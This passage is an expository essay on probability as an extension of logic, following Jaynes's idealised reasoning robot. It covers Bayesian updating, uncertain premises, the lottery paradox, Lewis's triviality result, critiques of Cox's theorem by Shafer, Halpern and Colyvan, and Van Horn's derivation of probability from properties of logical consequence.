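The policeman is right to be almost certain, although dishonesty makes this behaviour only 5% probable. In the weather example, rain makes clouds certain, yet seeing clouds raises the probability of rain only to 0.4, because clouds are common on dry mornings too. How strongly evidence supports A depends on how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if A is false. This ratio is 50,000 for the policeman and less than three for clouds. Jaynes makes the same point by noting that P(B | A ∧ X) can't exceed 1, so a large rise in the probability of A is possible only if B was very improbable beforehand.

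The calculation also explains why a policeman who kept meeting innocent men in such situations would learn to ignore them. His experience would raise P(B | ¬A ∧ X). The table shows the effect if the other two numbers stay the same.

| P(B given ¬A and X) | P(A given B and X) |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the last row, honest and dishonest men are equally likely to behave this way, so the evidence does not change the probability that the man is dishonest. If honest men were more likely to behave this way, the same evidence would lower that probability.

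The robot may also have to withdraw its conclusion. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when a reasoner adds more, but new information can lower a high probability. Suppose the man now produces papers showing that he owns the shop. Perhaps an honest man in this position could do so half the time, but a dishonest one only once in 10,000 cases. Applying Bayes' theorem again lowers the probability of dishonesty from 0.998 to about 0.09. The first answer was still correct for the information the policeman had then.

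### Uncertain premises

Everything in X counts as certain, so a reasoner who is unsure of a premise has to treat it as a query and give it a probability on some other background knowledge. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks how recognising an argument as valid should limit someone's opinion of its conclusion when they are unsure of its premises.

The uncertainty of a proposition is 1 minus its probability. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, and Ernest Adams later developed the theorem. It holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

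If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 0.2, so their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.8. It is exactly 0.8 if the premises are never false together. Likewise, in the first strong syllogism, if P(A → B | X) and P(A | X) are both 0.9, then P(B | X) is between 0.8 and 0.9. With ten premises of probability 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0. If the ten premises are independent, their conjunction still has a probability of about 0.35, but the theorem doesn't assume independence.

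Superfluous premises don't affect the validity of a deduction, but they loosen this bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an argument from the premises A, B, C and D to the conclusion A ∧ (B ∨ C). The premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the bound is their sum, 9/11. The argument doesn't need D, and leaving it out lowers the bound to 5/11. The conclusion also needs only one of B and C. In 1975 Adams and Howard Levine proved a sharper theorem that gives each of these two premises half weight, which lowers the bound to 3/11.

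### The lottery

A lottery shows how large the loss can be. Suppose X is the information that exactly one of 100 tickets will win, with nothing to distinguish the tickets. For each ticket, the proposition that it loses has probability 0.99. The conjunction of these propositions has probability 0, because X implies that one ticket wins. Its uncertainty is therefore 1, which is the sum of the 100 individual uncertainties of 0.01 and the most that the theorem allows.

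The philosopher Henry Kyburg used such lotteries to pose a paradox. It seems reasonable to accept a proposition once it is probable enough, and also to accept whatever follows from accepted propositions. A person who accepts everything with a probability of at least 0.99 would accept that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on. They would then have to conclude that no ticket wins, although they know that one does. A stricter threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because it arises again in a larger lottery. With 1,000 tickets, for example, each ticket loses with probability 0.999.

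Jaynes's robot avoids the paradox because it never treats a probable proposition as certain. It calculates a probability of 0.98 for "tickets 1 and 2 both lose" and 0.5 for "the first fifty tickets all lose". But it can't settle a question as probable enough and then reason from the answer as if it were a fact, as people do all the time. In a long argument, the robot has to work out the probability of the whole conjunction.

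### "If A then B" and "B given A"

When X contains A → B, both P(A → B | X) and P(B | A ∧ X) equal 1. When the conditional is uncertain, the two probabilities can differ. For a fair die, let A be "the outcome is six" and B "the outcome is odd". The conditional A → B is false only if the outcome is six, so P(A → B | X) = 5/6. But a six is never odd, so P(B | A ∧ X) = 0.

The conditional scores so well because it is true whenever A is false, and A is usually false. In general, the product and sum rules give

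P(A → B | X) − P(B | A ∧ X) = P(¬A | X) · P(¬B | A ∧ X)

For the die, the right side is 5/6 × 1. The right side can never be negative, so the conditional is always at least as probable as B given A. The two probabilities are equal only if A is certain, or if B is certain once the robot assumes A.

The difference affects which inferences are reasonable. In classical logic, ¬A entails A → B, so "the outcome isn't six" entails "if the outcome is six, it is odd". Adams (1965) argues in *The Logic of Conditionals* that the classical treatment of "if" leads to fallacies, and proposes judging such inferences by whether a person would be justified in asserting the conclusion, not by truth. He sees a danger when the conclusion has the form "if A, then B" and learning A would force the reasoner to withdraw a premise. In the die example, anyone who learned that the outcome was six would have to give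 up "the outcome isn't six", and would have no reason left to expect an odd number.

### Why no proposition can replace the bar

The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition has a probability that always equals the probability of B given A. Replacing A → B with a proposition that has a more complicated meaning therefore doesn't help, and the robot can't treat a conditional plausibility as the plausibility of a certain kind of statement.

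In outline, his proof starts by supposing that there is such a proposition, C. Then P(C | Y) must equal P(B | A ∧ Y) for every premise Y that leaves A possible. Suppose also that X allows A to be true both with B and without it.

1. Let Y be B ∧ X. Then P(C | B ∧ X) = P(B | A ∧ B ∧ X) = 1, since the premise now contains B.
2. Let Y be ¬B ∧ X. Then P(C | ¬B ∧ X) = P(B | A ∧ ¬B ∧ X) = 0, since the premise now contains ¬B.
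3. C is true either together with B or together with ¬B. Adding the two cases gives P(C | X) = 1 × P(B | X) + 0 × P(¬B | X) = P(B | X).
4. Let Y be X itself. Then P(C | X) = P(B | A ∧ X), so P(B | A ∧ X) must equal P(B | X).

The last line means that learning A never changes the probability of B, which is false. For a roll of a fair die, "odd" has probability 1/2, but given "at most 3" it has probability 2/3.

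Steps 1 and 2 require people to take their evidence as completely certain, so one could resist the proof by denying that they do. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepts this objection for ordinary people, who might have mistaken their evidence, and extends the proof to cases where evidence only becomes more probable. The simple proof already applies to Jaynes's robot, because the robot always adds new evidence to its premise and any proposition compatible with X can serve as evidence.

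Lewis also notes that the word "if" might express a different proposition for each state of belief, which would avoid his result because no single C would have to fit them all. This may help explain everyday speech, but Jaynes's robot can't use it, because its formulas have the same truth table whatever the premise says. Other proposals change what a conditional is. *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results* (Mura, 2021) develops Bruno de Finetti's idea that a conditional is neither true nor false when its "if" part is false. The probability laws of this system agree with the standard ones for ordinary sentences, but its conditionals are not propositions in Jaynes's sense.

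In Jaynes's logic, then, the bar adds something that the language of propositions can't express. Henderson warns that an expression containing the bar can't be part of another formula, because the bar is not a connective. The robot can judge how plausible A → B is given C, but it can't treat "B given A" as a proposition with its own plausibility, or use it as the antecedent of a conditional.

### What follows from contradictory premises

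In classical logic, a contradictory premise entails every proposition. Jaynes shows in section 2.6 how to derive any B from a contradiction: A entails A ∨ B, so A ∧ ¬A entails ¬A ∧ (A ∨ B), which entails B. The advantage is that the definition of logical consequence needs no exceptions. But a reasoner who has overlooked a contradiction can then prove anything, and no single proof reveals the problem.

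In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every proposition. Probabilities can't work the same way, because a proposition and its negation would both have probability 1, which violates the sum rule. The product rule doesn't determine a probability either. Suppose a robot has the premises "if it rains, there are clouds", "it is raining" and "there are no clouds", and someone asks for the probability of wind. The robot would have to divide the probability of wind together with all three premises by the probability of the three premises. Both are 0, so the result is undefined.

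Jaynes leaves A | X undefined when X is contradictory, on the grounds that no answer could be correct. The rules therefore apply only when the premises they condition on are consistent. For example, if X refutes B, then P(A ∧ B | X) is 0, but the product rule can't be used to calculate it as P(B | X) · P(A | B ∧ X), because P(A | B ∧ X) is undefined. The robot also can't rely on getting an answer until it has established that its premises are consistent.

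Jaynes found this gap useful. When the premises of a problem contain a hidden contradiction, a computer program that calculates probabilities from them crashes, and he came to value the crash as a warning that he had set up the problem badly. If the program prints valid numbers instead, he concludes that the premises are consistent. This works only if the program calculates the total probability of the premises and detects when it is exactly 0. A program that estimates or rounds the total could miss the contradiction.

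Van Horn also defines plausibility only for satisfiable premises at first. But when he states the laws of probability, he adopts the convention that P(A | X) = 1 for every A if X is contradictory. This matches classical logic and lets the product rule hold without exception: if X is satisfiable but refutes B, the rule reads 0 = 0 × 1. The sum rule fails on a contradictory premise, however, because A and ¬A both get probability 1 and their sum is 2. Van Horn therefore restricts the sum rule to satisfiable premises, along with the rule that refuted propositions have probability 0. A program that followed his convention would also lose Jaynes's warning, since it would assign probability 1 to every proposition given a contradictory premise.

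A premise can also have probability 0 without being contradictory. Many textbooks define the probability of A given B as P(A ∧ B)/P(B), which is undefined when P(B) is 0, even if B is not contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some logicians avoid this by taking conditional probability as the basic notion. Jaynes and Van Horn do the same with A | X, so in their systems the robot in principle lacks an answer only when the premise is contradictory.

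## Are the assumptions behind the derivation justified?

Like probability, other systems for handling uncertainty agree with deduction, returning "certain" when the premise entails the query and "impossible" when it refutes it. The claim that only the rules of probability are acceptable between these extremes depends on what Cox and Jaynes assumed about plausibility, and critics have attacked most of these assumptions. Van Horn's 2017 paper identifies which assumptions each critic disputes. Glenn Shafer objects to representing plausibility by a single real number and to the functions S and F, which give the plausibilities of ¬A and A ∧ B. Joseph Halpern questions whether plausibilities take enough different values for the proof to work. Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem presupposes classical logic.

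### One number for each proposition

Jaynes's robot gives every proposition a real number, so it can compare any two of them. Keynes denied that such comparisons are always possible. He imagined someone going for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more probable than no rain, nor less probable, nor equally probable, and the walker might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. If the two were equally probable, the slightest further sign of rain would make rain more probable, but it need not do so if they are incomparable.

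For a finite set of propositions, using real numbers requires little more than comparability, since anyone who can rank the propositions can number them in that order. Jaynes defends comparability in Appendix A of his book, but Van Horn, in his 2003 guide to the theorem, describes the defence as pragmatic. It doesn't prove that incomparable plausibilities are irrational. Halpern notes in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that Jaynes conceded in the 1996 draft that a partially ordered lattice of plausibilities, in which some pairs have no order, might be a reasonable alternative.

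Shafer objects that one number can't distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), he gives a reasoner separate degrees of belief in A and ¬A, which can add up to less than 1 and are both 0 when the reasoner has no evidence. In his example, someone who knows nothing about whether there is life in orbit around Sirius might divide probability equally between "life" and "no life", which gives life 1/2. If the same person instead lists three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets), equal division gives life 1/3. Shafer's degrees of belief in life and in no life are both 0 whichever list is used.

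Van Horn replies, with an argument he thinks comes from Jaynes, that the two lists contain different information. Someone who lists "life" alongside "planets without life" and "no planets" has added to the premise the knowledge that life needs a planet. The robot is therefore answering two different questions, and its answers may differ. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't tell someone who feels simply ignorant which premise to write down.

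Another motive for using more than one number is the idea that a coin has a true but unknown physical probability of landing heads. Henry Kyburg represented this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. Bayesians instead put a single probability distribution over the possible physical values, so they again need a way to represent ignorance. Van Horn's final, practical argument for a single number is that it is the simplest option and lets a decision-maker choose the action with the highest expected utility, a rule that theories with two numbers lack.

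### The functions for "not" and "and"

Anyone who accepts Shafer's two numbers must give up the function S. If a proposition is known to be false, belief in it is 0 and belief in its negation is 1. Belief that there is life around Sirius is also 0, but so is belief that there is none. S would therefore have to map 0 to both 1 and 0, which no function can do.

Van Horn (1999) defended S in an email discussion, *Re: About Cox approach*. He argued that exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so any evidence for A is evidence against ¬A. Believing A more without believing ¬A less, he argued, would allow that both might be true. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of Shafer's theory, asked in reply whether Van Horn had read about belief functions and possibility theory. Van Horn said that he had not studied them.

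An example shows why the argument doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a neighbour reports that it rained last night. The neighbour is reliable with probability 0.8, and otherwise the report is worthless as evidence, though it may still be true. In Shafer's theory, belief in rain rises from 0 to 0.8, while belief in a dry night stays at 0 because no evidence supports it. The report still counts against a dry night, because further evidence could now raise belief in one to at most 0.2, rather than 1. There is no contradiction, because belief in this theory measures how far the evidence proves a proposition.

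Jaynes's robot can express all of this, with 0.8 as the ordinary probability that the neighbour is reliable. But the robot must also assign a probability to rain given that the report is worthless, which Shafer's reasoner declines to do. The dispute is therefore about whether a reasoner must assign a probability when the evidence doesn't supply one.

Belief functions also violate the assumption that a single function F gives the plausibility of a conjunction. Suppose the outcome of a draw is 1, 2 or 3, and the evidence has an even chance of proving "1 or 2" and otherwise proves "1 or 3". Belief in "1 or 2" is 1/2. Given "1 or 2", the second case proves that the outcome is 1, so belief in 1 given "1 or 2" is also 1/2. Belief in 1 itself is 0, since neither case proves it on its own. F would therefore have to give 0 for inputs of 1/2 and 1/2, but it has to give 1/4 for the same inputs when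 the conjunction is two heads in two fair coin tosses.

A critic may accept that F exists but doubt that it must be strictly increasing. A robot could assign 1 to propositions that are certain, 0 to those that are impossible, and 1/2 to all others, thus distinguishing only the three verdicts of classical logic. Its rule for "not" is 1 − x, its rule for "and" is the minimum, and it never contradicts itself. But no change of scale turns its values into probabilities, because for a die roll it gives "2" and "an even number" the same value. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published an example with the same two functions in 1990.

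Requiring strictness excludes this robot, as does requiring that an extension of logic add something. Van Horn admits, however, that not everyone finds strictness obvious. Some people require only that raising one input of F never lower the plausibility of A ∧ B.

Possibility theory is the best-known system that uses the minimum. It gives each truth assignment a degree of possibility, with 1 for at least one of them, and a proposition is as possible as the most possible assignment that makes it true. In the weather example, suppose the degrees are:

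- 1 for neither rain nor clouds
- 0.7 for clouds only
- 0.4 for rain and clouds
- 0 for rain without clouds

The possibility of rain is then 0.4 and the possibility of clouds 0.7, while "no rain" and "no clouds" both have possibility 1. Each proposition also has a necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so "no rain" has necessity 0.6.

The minimum alone doesn't lead to possibility theory. In *The Geometry of Knowing*, Moriba Jah derives the possibility of A ∨ B as the larger of the two separate values by combining the minimum with a rule for "not". But if A has the value 0.6 and ¬A has 0.4, then A ∨ ¬A gets 0.6, although his own axioms require 1. Possibility theory also has to give up S, because in the weather example S would have to turn the value 1 into both 0.4 and 0.7.

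Giving up S is enough. One version of possibility theory defines the possibility of rain given clouds as 0.4/0.7, so F is ordinary multiplication and strictly increasing. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) derives a matching learning rule from its own axioms, using an associativity equation like Cox's in the proof. Under this rule, evidence multiplies the ratio between the possibilities of two hypotheses by exp(−wΔ), where w is a positive constant and Δ is the difference between their losses, which measure how badly each hypothesis fits the data. Smets likewise found requirements that lead to belief functions. A uniqueness theorem can therefore support each system, so the choice among them depends on the assumptions.

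### Halpern's twelve outcomes

Halpern's objection applies even if one accepts real numbers, S and a strictly increasing F. Cox and Jaynes derive the associativity equation by calculating the plausibility of A ∧ B ∧ C in two ways. This proves the equation only for values x, y and z that occur together as the plausibilities of C, of B given C, and of A given both. Solving the equation requires it to hold for all values, but in a finite problem most combinations never occur.

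To show that the gap matters, Halpern constructs a problem with twelve possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. Each outcome has a weight, and plausibilities are ratios of weights, almost as in ordinary probability. The outcomes form four groups of three, and large multipliers keep the weights of different groups far apart. These multipliers cancel within a group, so the table omits them. Each row shows a robot narrowing three outcomes to two and then to one.

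| Weights in the group | First two outcomes, given all three | First outcome, given the first two | First outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The only irregularity is that, when the premise allows all three outcomes of the last group, Halpern moves a tiny positive weight δ from the first outcome to the second. In every row, F must map the first two plausibilities to the third.

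F isn't associative, because F[F(x, y), z] and F[x, F(y, z)] differ when x = 11/19, y = 5/11 and z = 3/5. The second row gives F(x, y) = 5/19, and the last row then gives F[F(x, y), z] = (3 − δ)/19. The first row gives F(y, z) = 3/11, and the third row then gives F[x, F(y, z)] = 3/19.

No rescaling can fix this. If some rescaling obeyed the product rule, the rescaled versions of 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 would both equal the product of the rescaled x, y and z, so two different plausibilities would have the same probability.

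Nothing else about the example looks wrong. S(x) = 1 − x, and the plausibilities of mutually exclusive propositions add. Halpern proves that F can be infinitely differentiable, and strictly increasing except where an input is 0. The robot also never reaches two different answers to the same question, because its problem contains no chain of three steps with the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5.

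Jeff Paris had already noticed the gap, and his 1994 proof adds the condition that the triples of values that occur are dense, meaning they come arbitrarily close to every combination of three numbers between 0 and 1. Continuity then extends the equation to all values. But a dense set is infinite, so this version doesn't apply to a problem such as a single roll of two dice taken alone. Paris found the condition unappealing.

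Halpern first thought that Cox had overlooked the problem too. He withdrew this criticism in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, after Paul Snow pointed out that Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes the equation for all values. But he thinks the assumption doesn't make the theorem any more attractive. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on another scale, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility. The proof also needs Cox's equation for S to hold for values that never occur, and Halpern finds it hard to see that equation as natural.

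### One plausibility function for every problem

Whether the counterexample refutes Jaynes depends on what a plausibility function is. In his 2017 paper, Van Horn finds three readings in the literature. Halpern allows a different function for each problem. Cox and Paris seem to use a single function that also depends implicitly on information about the problem. Jaynes uses a single function whose premise contains all the relevant information. Van Horn adopts Jaynes's reading and compares the function to logical consequence, which logicians don't redefine for each subject.

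A robot that uses the same function for every problem can't limit it to Halpern's twelve outcomes. Suppose it also reasons about drawing a ball from an urn of 19, of which 11 are wooden. Five of the wooden balls are red, and three of the red wooden balls are striped. If it gives plausibility 11/19 to drawing a wooden ball, 5/11 to a wooden ball being red, and 3/5 to a red wooden ball being striped, it can calculate the plausibility of drawing a striped red wooden ball in two ways. Halpern's F yields (3 − δ)/19 one way and 3/19 the other, an inconsistency that desideratum IIIa forbids.

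Halpern had considered this reply himself. He proves that the theorem holds if the same F and S apply to a family of finite problems and the plausibility values that occur across the family are dense, and he grants that this seems to fit the philosophy of Cox and Jaynes. He also proves a version in which the robot adds irrelevant propositions, such as the results of coin tosses, to its original problem. He objects that the robot must then assign plausibilities to propositions unrelated to its problem, and that it can't use a notion of belief with only finitely many degrees.

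Van Horn answers that Halpern gives no reason for wanting finitely many degrees of plausibility, and that a logic for a single problem would be of little use. He also questions whether a finite problem has only finitely many plausibilities. For example, the plausibility of the single proposition that a certain radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on the half-life in the premise, which could have had any of a continuous range of values before it was measured.

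Having only finitely many degrees of plausibility is hard to defend if F is strict. Suppose a robot can consider any number of unrelated propositions, each with the same intermediate plausibility. Each added proposition makes the conjunction strictly less plausible without making it impossible, so the robot needs infinitely many degrees. Someone who wants finitely many has to reject either strictness or the idea that one function applies to every problem. Halpern considers strictness fairly easy to justify.

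Even with a single function, the values are dense only if there are premises that produce them, and Jaynes's derivation never states this as an assumption.

### Excluded middle

Jaynes's derivation treats A and ¬¬A as the same proposition, which is why S[S(x)] = x. It also relies on the law of excluded middle, which makes A ∨ ¬A certain on every premise. Neither step is valid in intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, where one can assert A ∨ ¬A only if one can prove or refute A.

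Colyvan argues in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that the theorem doesn't show that the probability calculus is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. The theorem assumes excluded middle, so someone who rejects that law for some subject has no reason to accept the theorem there.

A comment on the web page *probability theory does not extend logic* connects this objection with Shafer's, using an interpretation of intuitionistic logic in which propositions are open regions of a space. The negation of a region is everything outside it except the boundary. On a line, for example, if A is "less than zero", then ¬A is "greater than zero", and zero belongs to neither. If the region below zero has weight 0.5, zero itself has 0.2 and the region above has 0.3, then A has the value 0.5 and ¬A has 0.3. As with belief functions, the two values add up to less than 1,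 and the value of A doesn't determine the value of ¬A.

Jaynes claims in section 1.8 that logics with more than two truth values have no useful content that ordinary logic lacks. He argues that such a logic is either equivalent to two-valued logic on a larger set of propositions or inconsistent. Van Horn uses vague language to illustrate how to translate into two-valued logic. "Jim is tall" may be only partly true, but "Mary said that Jim is tall" is either true or false, and a robot can use it to reason about Jim's height.

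Jaynes's argument doesn't directly cover intuitionistic logic, because no finite number of truth values captures that logic, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1932. But a similar translation is possible. "A has a proof" and "¬A has a proof" are two ordinary propositions that can both be false, so the robot can give them probabilities of, for example, 0.5 and 0.3.

Such translations show that a classical reasoner can describe what users of another logic do, but they don't require those users to reason classically. This matters little for Jaynes's project, since he set out to extend classical logic, which includes excluded middle. But Colyvan's argument counts against the wider claim that every rational treatment of uncertainty must be probabilistic.

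### Proofs with weaker assumptions

Aubrey Clayton and Tom Waddington offer the most thorough repair in Jaynes's spirit, which Van Horn describes in his 2017 paper. They derive the density of plausibility values and the strictness of F from conditions they consider more intuitive. One condition is that consistently renaming the propositions in a query and its premise leaves the plausibility unchanged. This formalizes desideratum IIIc, which requires equivalent plausibilities for equivalent states of knowledge.

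The proof uses premises called N-urns, in which exactly one of N possibilities is true. If such a premise treats the possibilities alike, they are equally plausible, because plausibility doesn't depend on how they are named. The probability that the true one is among k of them is then k/N. Since N can be any whole number, these fractions are dense between 0 and 1. The urn with 19 balls shows how such premises can supply a chain of values missing from Halpern's problem.

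To prove strictness, Clayton and Waddington assume a limited form of the principle that A is less plausible than B if A entails B but B doesn't entail A. On this principle, "2" has to be less plausible than "an even number", which rules out the robot with only three values. Once they have proved density and strictness, little of the derivation remains, and they don't need to solve Cox's functional equations.

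The repair has drawbacks. Van Horn counts eleven assumptions, and the proof still presupposes that F exists. Jaynes derived the rules from desiderata I, II and IIIa, and then used IIIc only to find starting numbers. In the repaired proof, however, the rules depend on a principle of equal treatment, so a critic of that principle can also question the rules.

Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, assume neither continuity nor density. They instead require that changing the units of plausibility makes no difference, which implies that multiplying F's first input by a factor multiplies its output by the same factor. If certainty is 1, then F(1, y) = y, so F(x, y) = xy. They point out that Halpern's F violates the scaling condition, but so does the rule for combining odds, xy/(1 + x + y), which is only the product rule on another scale. The condition therefore assumes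 much of what Cox set out to prove, including the choice of scale.

Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin, whose work Van Horn mentions in his 2003 guide, give a version of the derivation for finite problems. They replace the assumption of dense values with the assumption that the robot can split a proposition into finer cases without gaining information. They also replace S with a rule for "or". When A and B are mutually exclusive, the plausibility of A ∨ B is a strictly increasing function of the plausibilities of A and B.

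*Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) likewise starts from finite sets of statements and a rule for "or". An explicit principle of universality requires the same function to apply to all of them, and the proof then shows that this function is associative. The values are complex numbers, and on a suitable scale the function becomes ordinary addition. Universality can therefore help establish associativity even without Cox's assumption of real numbers, but the general result is a theory of "quasi-probabilities", of which ordinary probability is a special case.

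### The objections that remain

Halpern's objection still applies to the proof as Jaynes published it, because Jaynes never says where the necessary range of values comes from. It doesn't apply to Jaynes's conception of the robot, since a single function with rich enough premises supplies that range. Halpern remains unpersuaded that anyone has to accept these added assumptions. In *Re: counterexample to cox*, a message to an email discussion, Halpern (1999) said he found none of the sufficient sets of assumptions "particularly compelling", although he called himself "a fan of probability".

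Shafer's objection is harder to answer, and in 2003 Van Horn considered it perhaps the most important remaining disagreement. Clayton and Waddington's repair doesn't address it. None of these proofs shows that a person is mistaken to assign 0 both to there being life around Sirius and to there being none. Jaynes's conclusion covers only rules that represent each plausibility by a single real number. A reasoner who uses a pair of numbers has rejected that condition, and Jaynes's reasons for imposing it are practical.

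## Can the same result be derived from properties of classical logic alone?

Many objections to Cox's theorem concern assumptions that have no counterpart in classical logic, such as real numbers or a continuous function for "and". In the 2017 paper, Van Horn drops these assumptions and instead requires the plausibility function to keep four properties of logical consequence. These requirements lead to the rules of probability, as Cox's assumptions do, but they also determine the numerical values. The probability of A given X is the proportion of the truth assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A.

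### The ranking that logic already supplies

Suppose the robot knows only A → B, "if it rains, there are clouds". This doesn't settle whether there is rain or whether there are clouds. However, every truth assignment consistent with this that has rain also has clouds, and one has clouds without rain. Clouds therefore can't be less plausible than rain, and Van Horn concludes that they must be more plausible.

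B is more plausible than A given X if X entails A → B but not B → A. Van Horn calls this the implication ordering. The condition holds when the truth assignments that satisfy both A and X are a proper subset of those that satisfy both B and X. If X entails both conditionals, the two sets are the same, and A and B are equally plausible.

For a die roll, where X is the premise that exactly one of six outcomes occurs, "1 or 2" ranks above "1", and "1, 2 or 3" ranks above "1 or 2". But the ordering is only partial. It doesn't rank "1" against "2", or even "1" against "2 or 3", because neither proposition entails the other. It also changes with the premise. If the robot learns that the outcome isn't 2, "1 or 2" becomes equivalent to "1".

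### The four requirements

The requirements use the connective ↔, where A ↔ B is true when A and B have the same truth value.

- R1, equivalence: if X and Y are logically equivalent, and X entails A ↔ B, then A | X = B | Y.
- R2, definitions: if the letter s doesn't occur in A, X or E, then A | X = A | (s ↔ E) ∧ X.
- R3, irrelevant information: if Y is satisfiable and has no letters in common with A or X, then A | X = A | Y ∧ X.
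- R4, implication ordering: if X entails A → B but not B → A, then A | X < B | X.

R1 holds for logical consequence because rewriting a premise in an equivalent form doesn't change what follows from it. For example, anything that follows from A → B also follows from ¬A ∨ B. The query can also be rewritten, and the two versions need only be equivalent given the premise. If the premise is that it is cloudy whenever it rains, then "rain" and "rain and clouds" are either both true or both false, so they must be equally plausible.

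R2 reflects the way mathematicians introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. Suppose the robot adopts the letter s for "it rains or the wind blows". It can now prove new things about s, but nothing new about rain or wind. R2 requires that the plausibilities of propositions without s also stay the same.

R3 extends the same idea to facts about another subject. Adding "Beethoven was born in Bonn" to a premise about the weather doesn't let us prove anything new about rain, so it shouldn't change the plausibility of rain.

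These three requirements only require certain plausibilities to be equal, so a function that gave every proposition the same plausibility would satisfy all of them. R4 rules out such a function by requiring plausibilities to preserve the distinctions in the implication ordering. Here < stands for some ordering of the plausibility values. The ordering may be partial, and the values need not be numbers.

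Together, R1 and R2 let the robot rename a letter without changing the plausibility. To rename A as C, the robot introduces C by the definition C ↔ A and replaces A with C everywhere else. Since A now occurs only in that formula, the robot can treat the formula as a definition of A and drop it. The robot can use the same steps to replace a letter with its negation.

In the weather premise A → B, replacing A (rain) with ¬B (no clouds) and B (clouds) with ¬A (no rain) gives ¬B → ¬A, which is equivalent to the original premise. It follows that rain is exactly as plausible as a clear sky given this premise, a result that is far from obvious.

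### From four requirements to a fraction

The proof first reduces every query and premise to a standard form. For the plausibility of rain on the premise A → B, it works as follows:

1. The premise leaves three truth assignments, and the robot defines a new letter for each: C₁ ↔ A ∧ B, C₂ ↔ ¬A ∧ B and C₃ ↔ ¬A ∧ ¬B. By R2, the plausibility of A doesn't change.
2. Given the enlarged premise, A is true exactly when C₁ is. By R1, the robot can ask about C₁ instead.
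3. The enlarged premise is equivalent to "exactly one of C₁, C₂ and C₃ is true" together with A ↔ C₁ and B ↔ C₁ ∨ C₂. By R1, the robot can use this version.
4. The last two formulas are now definitions of A and B, which occur nowhere else. By R2, the robot can drop them.

The remaining problem is to find the plausibility of C₁ given that exactly one of three cases is true, and it no longer involves rain or clouds. If the query had been B, the robot would have ended with the query C₁ ∨ C₂ and the same premise.

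The method works for any query A and satisfiable premise X. If n truth assignments satisfy X, and m of these also satisfy A, then A | X equals the plausibility that one of the first m cases is true, given that exactly one of n cases is true. So the plausibility depends only on m and n, whatever the problem's subject. Van Horn based this step on the urns that Clayton and Waddington used to repair Cox's theorem.

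The second stage shows that the plausibility of A depends only on the ratio of m to n. Suppose the robot adds to its premise that exactly one of k unrelated outcomes occurs, for example the k faces of a die in another room. By R3, the plausibility of A stays the same. But each of the n original cases can now occur with any of the k outcomes, so there are kn cases, and km of them make A true. A proposition true in one case out of three is therefore as plausible as one true in two out of six.

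In the third stage, the robot uses R4 to order the ratios. To compare one case out of three with one out of two, it rewrites them as two out of six and three out of six. Given that exactly one of six cases is true, "case 1 or 2" entails "case 1, 2 or 3" but not conversely, so the first is strictly less plausible. Since any two fractions have a common denominator, the robot can compare every pair of plausibilities this way. For a die roll, the implication ordering doesn't rank "1" against "2 or 3", but the robot can now rank them by their plausibilities, 1/6 and 2/6.

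Different fractions thus stand for different plausibilities, and a larger fraction always stands for a greater one. Using the fractions as labels gives

P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments satisfying A ∧ X) / (number of truth assignments satisfying X)

It doesn't matter whether the count includes letters that occur in neither A nor X, because each extra letter doubles both numbers.

The rules of probability now follow by arithmetic. Suppose that n assignments satisfy X, p of them also satisfy B, and m of those p also satisfy A. Then m/n = p/n × m/p, which is the product rule. If q of the n assignments satisfy A, the other n − q satisfy ¬A, so the fractions q/n and (n − q)/n add up to 1, which is the sum rule.

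As with Cox's theorem, the result is unique only up to a change of scale.

### The weak syllogisms by counting

This formula lets the robot reason about rain without any initial probabilities. The premise A → B leaves three cases: rain with clouds, clouds only, and neither. New information rules out some of these cases, and the robot counts the ones that remain.

| What the robot learns | Cases left | Probability of rain | Probability of clouds |
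|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No clouds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clouds | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| No rain | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The rows for rain and for no clouds show the two strong syllogisms. In the first two weak syllogisms, clouds raise the probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/2, and the absence of rain lowers the probability of clouds from 2/3 to 1/2. Bayes' theorem gives the same probabilities.

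In the earlier weather example, rain had a probability of 0.2 and clouds 0.5. The robot in that example had more information than this one, which is given only that it is cloudy whenever it rains. Its answer of 1/3 is correct for that information alone, but anyone with experience of weather knows more than that.

### Why three verdicts are too few

Van Horn notes that a robot limited to the three verdicts of classical logic satisfies R1, R2 and R3, because its answers depend only on what follows from the premise. It fails R4 on the weather premise, which leaves both rain and clouds undecided even though clouds rank higher.

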